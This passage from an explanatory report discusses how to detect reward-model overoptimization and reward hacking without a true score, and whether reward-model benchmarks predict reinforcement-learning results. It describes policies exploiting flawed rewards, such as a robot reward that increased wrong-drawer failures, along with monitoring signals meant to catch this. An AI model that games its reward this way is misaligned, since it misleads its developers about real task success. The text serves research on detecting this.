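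Intervals should account for the same sources of variation as the claim they support. Luo and colleagues resampled both the training runs and the test conditions to compute their intervals. Raychev and colleagues resampled only their stored comparisons between stories. Five of their eight differences in peak rating had 95% intervals above zero, but those intervals don't include the variation that would come from training the policies again.

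### What to watch when there is no true score

Four measurements can still warn that a run needs attention.

The policy's distance from the checkpoint is the easiest measure to record, either as KL divergence or as the average change in actions. A large distance means the reward model is probably scoring unfamiliar behaviour, which isn't necessarily bad. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the Robometer reward increased wrong-drawer failures, but the policies trained on it ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that didn't. Distance alone therefore couldn't have identified the faulty reward.

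An ensemble's disagreement about current attempts needs a baseline, such as its disagreement on part of the recorded session that none of its models trained on. If the disagreement was 0.05 there and is now 0.20, the agent has probably moved into situations where the labels don't determine the reward. Unchanged disagreement is less informative, because the models can all make the same error.

The reward model's accuracy on fresh behaviour is more informative but needs new labels, which should stay out of training. With 60 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other policies' outputs can be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces. But Wen and colleagues found that taking replies from the policy being trained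 didn't consistently improve predictions of how training would turn out, and that the quality of the replies in each pair mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs set a very good reply against a middling one, so new labels should include close comparisons between the agent's better attempts as well as comparisons of successes with obvious failures.

Counting failures by type can reveal changes that an average hides. An evaluator can watch 100 attempts from each of a few checkpoints and record how often the agent stalls, circles or goes for the wrong object. If a failure never occurs in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be about 3%, which may be too high for a robot that could break something.

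For language models, the policy's internal activity may offer another signal. Huang and colleagues compared the hidden states for eight overoptimized replies and eight normal ones and found clear differences. But they already knew which replies were overoptimized, and a comparison of only 16 replies can't show how often an alarm based on hidden states would be wrong or whether it would detect a new kind of reward hacking.

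### Can a benchmark replace the training run?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but many researchers use a benchmark instead because a full run is expensive. A typical benchmark uses a fixed set of good and bad replies and measures how often the reward model scores the good reply higher. How useful a benchmark is for planning a post-guidance phase depends on how well that accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance.

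Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and used the other nine to train policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Shang and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 with 13 reward models of more varied origin. Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, and accuracy probably captures that better than most other differences.

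In the results from Malik and colleagues, how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance also depends on how the model is used. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 replies, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the lowest scores predicted worse policies, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly helped, because they had been developed from a different base model than the policy. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to a reward model's performance unless one also knows the setting where it will be used.

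*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness provides a true reward. It measured overoptimization as the area between the learned-reward and true-reward curves, divided by the area under the true-reward curve. For example, if the true reward averages 2 over the run and the learned reward is always 1 higher, the measure is 0.5. This measure was closely related to the results of reinforcement learning, but computing it required more than 500,000 scored replies per reward model.

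Kim and colleagues then looked for a test that would predict overoptimization with less computation. A reward model's accuracy at preferring human solutions to wrong answers from GPT-4 explained only 1–3% of the variation in overoptimization. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), and the wrong answers were usually much longer, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. A test that compared three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models explained 84–94%. But the tests that best predicted overoptimization weren't the best at predicting the policies from reinforcement learning, so Kim and colleagues advise against designing a benchmark around overoptimization alone.

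Luo and colleagues found that a more specific measurement worked better for their robots. In the experiments where the drawer policy could choose only among fixed noise patterns, Robometer's accuracy at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of just 0.10 with the later change in those failures. The difference between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and the average score of all attempts, which their check before training uses, had a correlation of 0.80 with that change.

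A benchmark is therefore most useful for discarding poor reward models before comparing the rest in a few short training runs. This can save a lot of time and money when training a robot or a large language model. For a small agent like the one in the maze, which completes the phase in 50 minutes, repeating the phase several times may take less time than building a benchmark good enough to predict the result.
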